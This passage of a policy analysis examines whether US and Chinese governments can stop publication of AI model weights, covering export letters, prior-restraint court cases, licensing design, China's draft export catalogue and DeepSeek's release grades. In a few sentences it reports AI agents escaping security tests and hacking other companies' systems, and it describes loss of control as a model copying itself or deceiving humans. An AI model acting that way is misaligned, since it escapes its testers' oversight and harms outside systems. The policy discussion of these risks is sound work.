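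A letter sent before publication would have a stronger legal basis than one sent after, since unpublished weights can be subject to the export rules. It is untested whether the government could use such a letter to forbid posting weights to the whole public, and a court would have to consider the constitutional limits on licensing publication. Sanctions law, which the Treasury administers, is not an easy alternative. It also has an exception for "informational materials" and, according to Harvard Law Review, is a weaker basis than the export rules.

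### A voluntary review without open models

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials were to design secret tests of models' cyberattack abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

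Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing of the development, publication or release of AI models. Lutnick could still demand a licence ten days later because he relied on export law, and the executive order left agencies' existing powers unchanged. At the House hearing, Kessler said that companies which avoided the voluntary process now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat is credible for a company that hosts its models, but a developer that publishes weights has less reason to worry about it once the upload is finished.

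On 4 August White House officials told leading AI companies that the review would not cover open-weight models. The reports differ slightly in emphasis. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* focuses on Chinese models, while Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reports an exemption for American ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes an exemption for open models. Outsiders cannot check the exact wording because the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026).

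Officials did not give a full public explanation either. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest when he said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that the framework had to be flexible. He argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That argument applies to compulsory rules of any kind, so it doesn't explain why a voluntary review should include hosted models but not open ones.

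Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that open models were good for AI's long-term development and security. Just Security published an argument that shutting down American open-weight development would probably fail to slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. According to an essay in Lawfare, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models while officials were considering sanctions and liability for companies that host Chinese models. NVIDIA sells chips used to run models, so it profits when models are easy to get. These are also mainly arguments against bans rather than against voluntary testing.

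This is MacCarthy's (2026) main complaint in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from safety review. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the exemption, 1.2 would get less scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta could switch off 1.1 but could never withdraw 1.2 once its weights were published.

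Defenders of the exemption reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, although a host can at least respond. A better answer is that officials can test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and that result still holds after publication. The executive order already directs them to measure cyberattack capabilities, so the tests would suit open models well.

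Another objection is that the government could not enforce a ban on a model that failed. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a US ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares such a ban to laws against guns and child abuse images, which governments enforce imperfectly and still find worthwhile. He argues that American law can reach Hugging Face and the main cloud companies, and that driving a model underground would make it unattractive to ordinary users. As with Kimi K3, the ban would mostly affect casual users.

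MacCarthy accepts that foreign developers and data centres are the harder problem. He proposes making safety review a condition of selling any model in the United States, and using that condition as leverage in talks with China. Moonshot might care about American customers, but it could still publish weights without having any. A purely voluntary review gives the US even less leverage over a Chinese developer. The US government can download and test a Chinese model without permission once its weights are public, but by then anyone else can download it too.

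Extending the voluntary review to American developers' open models would be fairly simple. The review has no pass mark and gives officials no power to stop a release. But if they learned during those 30 days that a model was dangerous, Commerce could still send its letter while the developer had the only copy, an opportunity the government now lacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go further and make reviews compulsory for open and closed models alike, which would also suit Anthropic, whose open competitors charge less.

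Some members of Congress want a clearer statutory power to shut down AI systems. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked another company, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). For hosted models, such a power could replace the strained reading of export law that Lutnick used against Fable 5.

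## Courts asked to stop a publication: The Progressive and Defense Distributed

A US official who ordered a developer not to publish a model's weights would probably have to defend the order in court as a prior restraint. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press, and judges presume that a prior restraint violates it. No court has decided whether that protection covers model weights. But judges have ruled on two other publications that nobody could have taken back: a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb and a set of files for 3D-printing guns.

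### Why US courts prefer punishment afterwards

American judges let the government punish some publications that they would not let it block in advance. When a prosecutor charges a newspaper over a story it has printed, a jury can read the story and see what harm followed. A censor has to guess at the harm, and the public can't check the guess because it never sees the story. Censorship also takes less effort than prosecution, so officials are likely to use it more often.

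This preference assumes that later punishment is an adequate remedy. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close scandalous newspapers, but it allowed for cases where punishment would come too late. It said a wartime government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. In 1971 the court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam. Two justices would have accepted a ban only if the harm was direct, immediate and irreparable.

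Anyone who wants a court order before trial has to show that they face irreparable harm, which is harm that no later judgment can put right. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours to keep things as they are for a few days, and then a preliminary injunction, which usually lasts until the case ends. For either order, the judge also considers who will probably win, which side would suffer more from a mistake, and what the public interest requires. These temporary orders would very likely decide a dispute over weights, because if the judge refused one, the weights would be public long before any trial.

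### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its editor wanted to show that government secrecy about the bomb was ineffective. On 27 February the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued on 8 March, and Judge Robert Warren granted the order on 9 March.

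Warren then proposed mediation by a panel that would include two weapons scientists and two media representatives. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (W.D. Wis. 1979). Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation get one sooner by sparing it some dead ends. He did not think anyone could use it to build a bomb in a basement, since building one takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. Some of the information was already public, but Morland had needed skill to recognise what mattered and put it together. Warren also had a specific statute to rely on, unlike the judges in the Pentagon Papers case.

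He relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the mistake. Wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

The larger the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify a ban, as with a release of weights. If this were the only test, the government could stop almost any publication by describing a large enough catastrophe. The requirement that the harm be direct and immediate is meant to prevent this by making the government show how the publication would cause the harm. Warren thought the government had shown this, although the path from a magazine article to a foreign weapons programme and then to a war was long and uncertain.

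The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. Other newspapers published it, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October, nearly seven months after Warren's first order (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979).

Warren's order bound the magazine, its employees and its agents, but not other people who could find or work out the same facts. An enforcer who stops one laboratory out of 20 has a similar problem. However, Warren had argued that delay could itself be valuable, and his order did delay the article. It is hard to know whether the delay slowed any country's weapons programme.

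An injunction might work better against weights than it did against Morland's article, which contained ideas that another writer could work out from other sources. Nobody can work out a model's weights that way, so a rival would have to steal the file or train a comparable model. An order against the only holder could keep those weights private indefinitely, but it could not stop another laboratory from publishing a similar model. If open models are only a few months behind closed ones, an injunction might gain defenders about as much time as Warren's did.

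### Gun files already in circulation

Defense Distributed is a non-profit organisation that publishes computer files for making gun parts with a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine. The group posted its first files in December 2012 and later added the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. On 8 May 2013 the State Department told it to remove the files immediately and apply for approval. The department reasoned that posting the files where foreigners could download them amounted to exporting weapons data.

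People had already downloaded the Liberator files "hundreds of thousands of times", according to Judge Edith Jones's dissent in the Fifth Circuit case *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). Defense Distributed complied with the letter, since violations could bring fines of more than $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. But three years later the files were still on The Pirate Bay, a site that lists torrents. As with WizardLM-2, the publisher removed its own pages and other people kept the files available.

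The letter was more effective at stopping files the group had not yet published. In 2015 Defense Distributed sued, arguing that the approval rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and asked for permission to publish new files while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 two of the three appeal judges upheld his decision.

The majority compared the two possible mistakes much as Warren had. If they wrongly refused permission, Defense Distributed would lose its rights only until the case ended, but if they wrongly granted it, the new files "would remain online essentially forever", so temporary permission would in effect be permanent. Defense Distributed argued that a ban was absurd because people could already get the old files from The Pirate Bay. The majority took this as evidence that the new files would stay available too.

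Jones objected that the majority had avoided the main question of whether the restraint was lawful. Under Supreme Court precedent, losing the right to speak even briefly is an irreparable harm, and Defense Distributed had already waited more than three years. When the full court declined to rehear the case in March 2017, dissenting judges complained that the majority had relied on a "mere assertion" of national security (Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States*).

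The majority's comparison applies less strongly to weights. A gun file is still useful after three years in court, but an AI model of that age may be nearly worthless. A developer could therefore lose most of the value of publishing even if it eventually won. It would have good reason to call its own harm irreparable, and a judge would then have to compare two permanent losses of different sizes.

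### The Seattle order

In April 2018 the government reversed its position and reached a tentative settlement that would let Defense Distributed publish its files. The parties signed the agreement on 29 June, and it became public on 10 July. Defense Distributed invited people to sign up for downloads that would start on 1 August. On 27 July the State Department published the temporary rule change that allowed the release, and on 30 July eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it.

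Judge Robert Lasnik of the Western District of Washington signed a restraining order in Seattle at 4:35 pm on 31 July 2018, the day before the planned release. In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, he wrote that the states would probably suffer irreparable injury if the files went online. He weighed this against a further delay for a publisher who had already been under restrictions for five years.

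Defense Distributed reposted nine files on 27 July, before the announced date and as soon as it had permission, and took them down only after Lasnik's order. The files were back on its own site for about four days, a day longer than the public had access to Fable 5 before the June 2026 letter. An enforcer who plans around a publisher's stated release date could likewise act after the files are already out.

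Lasnik set out the arguments about harm more fully on 27 August, when the Western District of Washington replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction. The states argued that plastic guns could get past metal detectors, that people barred from owning guns could make them at home, and that the police could not trace them. Nobody claimed that these injuries could be repaired. The federal government argued that it was not responsible for harm inside the United States because its rules concerned exports, but Lasnik replied that there is no separate domestic internet.

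Defense Distributed argued that the damage was already done because the nine files were online. Lasnik doubted that they were easy to get, and he noted that the old restriction had made gun files harder to find and download. He thus treated a restriction that only partly worked as worth keeping. A judge who took the same view might block an official release of weights that had already leaked, as LLaMA's had, reasoning that many people would never look for the leaked copy.

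Lasnik found that the State Department had probably broken the law by changing its rules without giving Congress 30 days' notice. He did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the files. His order, directed at federal officials, restored the old approval requirement, so Defense Distributed could no longer publish the files lawfully without approval. The states could also cite the government's own earlier findings about the danger of the files. The United States has no comparable approval requirement for open weights, and its export rules largely exempt published technology, so a judge asked to stop an upload of weights would have much weaker legal grounds for doing so.

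### How long the judges had

| Dispute | First public act or notice | Order or demand | Interval | Already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | article reaches officials, 27 February | restraining order, 9 March | 10 days | scattered parts of the information |
| Defense Distributed, 2013 | first files posted, December 2012 | State Department letter, 8 May | about 5 months | the files themselves |
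| Defense Distributed, 2018 | settlement made public, 10 July | restraining order, 31 July | 21 days | nine files |

Warren and Lasnik each issued a restraining order the day after someone sued, so the judges were not the main cause of delay. In 2018, 20 of the 21 days passed before the states went to court, although they may have had nothing to challenge until the formal rule change on 27 July. A government that wanted to stop a release of weights could save time by preparing its case before the developer announced a date.

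The restraining orders also gave both sides time to collect evidence. The parties in *The Progressive* spent 17 days gathering statements from scientists, including the physicist Hans Bethe for the government. Lasnik's order lasted 27 days before he replaced it. A court could likewise block a release of weights on limited evidence and hold a proper hearing later. But the evidence would be harder to get. Warren could read the article himself, whereas a judge would need test results for a model, and before publication the developer may be the only one who can test the weights directly.

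Both publishers also made their plans known and obeyed the orders. *The Progressive* practically invited the government to sue. A court order is of little use against an anonymous uploader, or against a foreign company with no assets or staff in the United States.

### Bernstein and the argument over speech

Supporters of open weights often cite a dispute over encryption. In the early 1990s the US government put strong encryption on the same list as weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that computer code was speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list.

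In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the restrictions on publishing were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could rule again. SAN (2026), an American news outlet, reports that the case ended without a final appellate verdict. Bernstein's supporters got most of what they wanted, but not a binding precedent for code, let alone for weights.

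A programmer can read source code like Snuffle's and learn how it works, but nobody learns much by reading the trillions of numbers that make up a model's weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly give instructions to machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that courts have upheld some restrictions even on source code, which it calls "far more expressive than opaque model weights".

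Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite: language models are models of expressive activity, so they have a claim to be treated as pure speech. The essay admits that this is contestable and accepts that governments could still regulate AI systems. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to NTIA, also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

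The answer would affect how hard a restriction is to defend. If weights are pure speech, judges would probably apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means that works. If weights are mainly functional, judges would more likely apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important reason and allows somewhat broader rules. Preventing a biological attack would be a good enough reason under either test. The choice of test would matter most for broad rules, such as a ban on publishing any model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP, which would cover many harmless models.

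A clear ruling that weights are speech would not make every restriction unlawful. Morland's article was plainly speech, and Warren still blocked its publication. If courts ruled that weights are not speech, officials would still need a legal power to act and would have to follow the required procedures, which the State Department failed to do in 2018. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which examines model licensing, likewise concludes that First Amendment protection would not rule out regulation and that administrative law imposes its own limits. The June 2026 lawsuit over access to Fable 5 left the speech question open because it challenged the order under export law and made no First Amendment argument.

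### Licensing against the clock

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This would be a sensible precaution, because a court that later decided weights were speech could strike down a system without these protections just when the government needed it to stop a dangerous release.

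The Supreme Court set the basic protections in disputes over film censorship and obscenity. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a censor must either license a film within a short, fixed period or go to court and prove that the law allows a ban. Only a judge can impose a lasting ban, and the judge must decide promptly. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), which concerned pictures seized by customs officers, the Court gave the government 14 days to start a case and the trial court 60 days to decide it.

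The arms-export rules that Defense Distributed faced offered much less protection:

| Protection | Film and customs cases | Arms-export rules, as applied to Defense Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Agency decision | license or go to court, within 14 days in the customs case | 45 days to decide whether the rules apply, then a nominal 60 days for a licence |
| Time actually taken | not applicable | nearly two years for the 45-day decision alone |
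| Grounds for refusal | limited by law | national security, world peace or whatever is "otherwise advisable" |
| Review by a judge | within 60 days in the customs case | none for a refused licence |

A regime for weights would therefore need published criteria that let developers tell whether their models are covered. It would also need to put the burden of proof on the government, set short deadlines, and give refused developers quick access to a judge. If the government missed a deadline, the rule that protects developers most would let them publish.

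The American system of 2026 does not even have published criteria. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that, as of 13 October, the administration had still not released its framework. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports prior restraint for the leading laboratories' biggest models if formal procedures make it hard to abuse, but he fears that the government will improvise instead.

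One objection to these protections is that they use up the lead time. If officials need 30 days to test a model, the government then takes its full 14 days, and the court takes its full 60, the process would last 104 days. If the developer could publish until the government won in court, the weights would be out long before the judge ruled.

This is a serious problem if the government has to sue to stop each release. It is less serious if developers must wait for a licence, because the delay then falls on them and the government does not need advance warning of a release. But a harmless model could lose much of its value in 104 days. A licensing system would do less damage if it covered only a few highly capable models and decided easy cases in days.

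Deadlines also create a risk for the government. If the developer may publish once the deadline passes, a delay in testing can lead to a release that cannot be undone. Longer deadlines would reduce that risk but make the regime harder to defend in court. A possible compromise is to let a judge extend the deadline for a particular model when early tests have found something alarming.

A licensing rule would also simplify emergency hearings. If a developer announced a release without a licence, a judge could stop it after finding only that the rule covered the model and the developer had no licence. The judge could consider evidence about the model's dangers later. This would help mainly against an American company with a known release date.

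## China's registration and licensing of weights before export

American officials would probably have to defend a ban on publishing weights in court, but Chinese officials have more freedom to impose one. In August, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government could certainly stop its companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He inferred that the government had not considered models such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Two months later, it proposed requiring developers to obtain a licence before sending the weights of their most advanced models abroad.

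The commerce and science ministries published the proposal in Announcement 48 on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The catalogue, translated as MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), has one part for prohibited technologies and a longer part for restricted ones. The draft puts six of the AI technologies in the prohibited part and 17 in the restricted part, where exporters need a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

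The licensing rules are not yet law. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls them a consultation draft. However, a separate duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

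### What developers must already register

An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or lets its Chinese owner come under foreign control, according to *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), an account of the announcement by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通. The commerce ministry can add further cases by notice. The exporter must name itself, the recipient, the destination and the technology, and state the intended use and expected price.

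Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October must also be registered. A company that had signed a contract to supply a foreign customer with several versions of a model would have to register the versions it had not yet delivered. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of an export that must be registered.

The rule on foreign control makes it harder for a developer to avoid the export rules by moving abroad. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, connects the rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, they could treat a similar sale as an export.

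Registration is not a licence, and exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. In a Q&A reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry said it wanted to learn how much demand there was for such exports and to guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register, and thinks the government is collecting data before it decides what to license. Officials have no formal power to refuse a registration, but they can still call a company about an entry that worries them.

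### Three ways to need a licence

The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of large models that meet at least one of three thresholds. This technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the source code, the model's design, and methods for training it better or running it faster.

One threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, the same figure as in the short-lived US AI Diffusion Rule and California's AI safety law, SB 53. According to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites, no released Chinese model had reached it as of 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

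The threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOP can miss a very large and capable model. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so they favour designs like Kimi K3's, which uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training FLOP is six times the number of weights used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with K3's design would therefore need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, while a model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would need about 6 trillion.

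A second threshold of two trillion weights (which the draft calls parameters) covers models of this kind. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above it: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.AI had none, but all had models near or above one trillion, and ChinaTalk expected their next releases to exceed two trillion. Alibaba had announced plans in September for models of five to ten trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer could also design a model to stay just below the limit. K3 would need about 29% fewer weights, which might make it less capable but would not necessarily make it safe.

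The remaining threshold is a "global leading" level of ability, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten. The ranking can come from major testing organisations or large industrial platforms, and it can cover overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often differ. A small, cheap model could qualify through popularity alone. The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, in the week after its release on 17 October.

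This threshold has a timing problem if the aim is to control publication. It applies to the model's rank at the time of export, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's analysis. A model that nobody outside the company has used has no public record of use and perhaps no public test results. If the developer publishes the weights at launch, the model may enter the top ten only after the export is over. The test works better for a model that the developer hosts for some months before publishing the weights.

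Smaller models can come under the draft because of their training data. It would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", which regulators broadly define as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times combines the data and size tests, but both law firms list them separately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exemption for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the developer also meets conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing the important data. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that limit would allow up to 30 billion tokens of important data.

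The draft's entries on cyberattacks come closest to addressing the danger of a weapon-like release. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes and disguises malicious code, if it meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would not ban any model for its size alone. Some AI tools that find software vulnerabilities would require an export licence.

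### How the draft treats publication

The ministry asks whether restricted technology moves out of China. The table shows how the ministry would apply this test to a model in the restricted part of the catalogue.

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Requests to a hosted model through an app, website or programming interface | no licence |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | no licence |
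| Weights on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | licence, possibly automatic |
| Weights on a foreign customer's servers | licence |
| Weights newly published for download | licence, possibly automatic |
| Weights already public | outside the rules |

The treatment of hosted models makes sense because a host keeps control of its weights. The exemption for lightweight versions is harder to explain, because running a model on a phone puts some weights on the phone. The ministry presumably has in mind small models that reveal little about the full-size models.

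It is not yet clear whether posting weights online counts as an export. The offer of automatic licences for open-source exports implies that it does, since the ministry would not need to speed up approval of something that required none. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. But most of the situations that trigger registration are transactions with a buyer or licensee, and an open-weight release has no particular recipient. The release may still count as licensing technology abroad, because the public licence attached to the weights lets foreigners use them. Akin wrote on 20 November that the range of activities requiring registration remained unsettled.

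A developer could also post its weights on the Chinese platform ModelScope, where foreigners could immediately download them even though the developer had sent nothing across the border. An enforcer would presumably treat this as an export too, because otherwise whether the rule applied would depend on which website the developer chose.

IT之家's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that Announcement 48 excludes AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. The draft therefore can't control publication unless the first upload counts as an export. Otherwise, a developer could post the weights without a licence and immediately claim the exclusion. If the upload does need a licence, the exclusion protects only people who share the weights afterwards.

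For other restricted exports, the exporter usually applies to local commerce and science officials before starting serious negotiations, and they have 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence, which takes up to 15 more business days. The whole process takes up to nine weeks, not counting the negotiations, and requires a foreign customer to sign the contract. The ministry describes automatic licensing as amounting to approval on filing, which would leave officials almost no time to test a model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that companies can't rely on automatic licensing until the final rules are in force.

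A company might therefore wait nine weeks for permission to install its weights on one foreign bank's computers, but get permission almost at once to publish them for anyone, including the bank, to download. The ministry may want to support open-source development while keeping some control over commercial deals, since the rules make little sense as a way of keeping dangerous models from foreigners. ChinaTalk considers the rules on frontier models mainly a protection of intellectual property.

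Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, and a developer whose model fell under the proposed ban on malicious-code tools would have no licence to apply for. But according to Akin, the exclusion for public technology covers every AI entry in the draft, including the prohibited ones. If someone leaked a prohibited model, the export rules would no longer apply to people who shared the public copies.

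### Publishing before the rule takes effect

Models that are already public are excluded for the same reason that the United States exempts published technology, which is that a government can't usefully restrict a file after everyone has it. But if a government announces such a rule months in advance, developers have an incentive to rush out models above the thresholds. ChinaTalk noted this incentive, which exists because a model that is public when the rule takes effect stays exempt permanently.

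The incentive to publish early depends on what developers expect from the licensing system. Suppose a company would lose 10% of a release's value by publishing an unfinished model two months early, and all of it if it waited and was refused a licence. Publishing early is then the better choice if the company thinks the chance of refusal is above 10%. A credible promise of automatic licences lowers that expected chance and so weakens the incentive, at least for models that clearly fall in the restricted part of the catalogue. If officials might place a model under the cyberattack ban, its developer could expect a much higher chance of refusal and have a stronger incentive to hurry.

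Some developers knew about the plan well before October. According to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), officials began work on the revision in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who compared the published draft with a version from several months earlier found that officials had changed some of the AI entries in response to companies' concerns. These developers could therefore have rushed out models during the summer to avoid the rule.

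The known release dates give little sign of a rush. Moonshot published K3, which is above the size threshold, on 27 July, when leading companies may already have known of the plan. But it had announced the model eleven days earlier, so the release does not look hurried. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 the day after the plan's announcement, which left too little time to bring the release forward by much. DeepSeek also had no models above two trillion weights, though this one might have needed a licence because of its popularity. Alibaba had a stronger reason to hurry, since its largest models exceed the size threshold, yet it released its newest flagship without the weights while the licence rule was still a draft.

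Developers also have to deal with the same ministries over their next model. If a company conspicuously rushed out a release before the deadline, officials might be less helpful later or put pressure on it by means other than export law. The interim register adds to this pressure, because the company would have to file before an early export or break a rule already in force.

The government required registration from the day of the announcement, while it consulted on the permanent rule, but it did not do the same for licensing. An immediate licence requirement would have prevented a last-minute rush, but it would also have bound companies to thresholds that officials might soon change.

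### What the developers did

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translates the post as saying they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which makes registration sound like approval. 經濟通 reports Chinese wording closer to "completed" open-sourcing and overseas licensing, which could mean only that the companies filed their forms and went ahead. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and Stan's outlet had not verified the post.

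If the account is accurate, both companies completed registration within six days. DeepSeek's filing may have covered V4.1 Flash-1017, in which case registration took a day at most. It is also the best evidence so far that companies treat publishing weights as requiring registration. The next day MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 17% and those of Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, by more than 8%, after months of decline, according to 世界新聞網's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. Investors had apparently feared harsher rules.

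Alibaba may have withheld its flagship model's weights more for business reasons than because of the draft, which promised automatic licences for open-source exports. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and publishing the weights would let competitors host the model and undercut Alibaba's price. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) had already described it as uncertain whether Chinese companies' strategies for making money from open-weight models were viable in the long term. The draft did give Alibaba another reason to host the model rather than publish it, since hosted access needed no licence and nobody could be sure how automatic licensing would work.

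Openness suits a start-up better than a large company. Webster notes that it brings attention, investors and recruits, and that a company with few chips struggles to serve many users while it trains its next model. That shortage matters less if other people run the model on their own chips. Alibaba is already famous and has its own data centres, so it probably gains less from each release than a small company would. A start-up's reasons for openness also weaken as it grows, so more Chinese developers might close their best models even if the government never refused a licence.

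The draft more plausibly explains the cuts in hacking ability. Ding and Anderson reported that in November, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model that could attack critical infrastructure might fall under the proposed ban, for which no licence is available, so reducing that ability would help keep the model exportable. The developer gives up relatively little, because a large model can do most of its other work without this ability.

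Still, developers had other reasons to be careful. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the announcement. CrowdStrike's report on hackers using DeepSeek appeared in late October and was embarrassing for Chinese open-weight developers generally. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, may also have been sincere when he said at an event in Hong Kong in November that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

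Ding and Anderson give no measurements of how much hacking ability remained in either model. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing attack material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk. The change is at least included in the released weights, unlike a filter on a hosted service.

### DeepSeek's own limits on publication

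On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, which says that the company will keep publishing weights, but not for every model. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the contents in detail. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model, for instance because it copies itself or deceives them.

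Before a release, DeepSeek tests what the model can do in each risk area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the world's leading models available only through a controlled interface. Each risk area gets its own grade, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still face restrictions if it is unusually good at hacking.

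| Grade | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, committee approval; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | at least equal to the leading models | no publication unless the analysis finds a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally |

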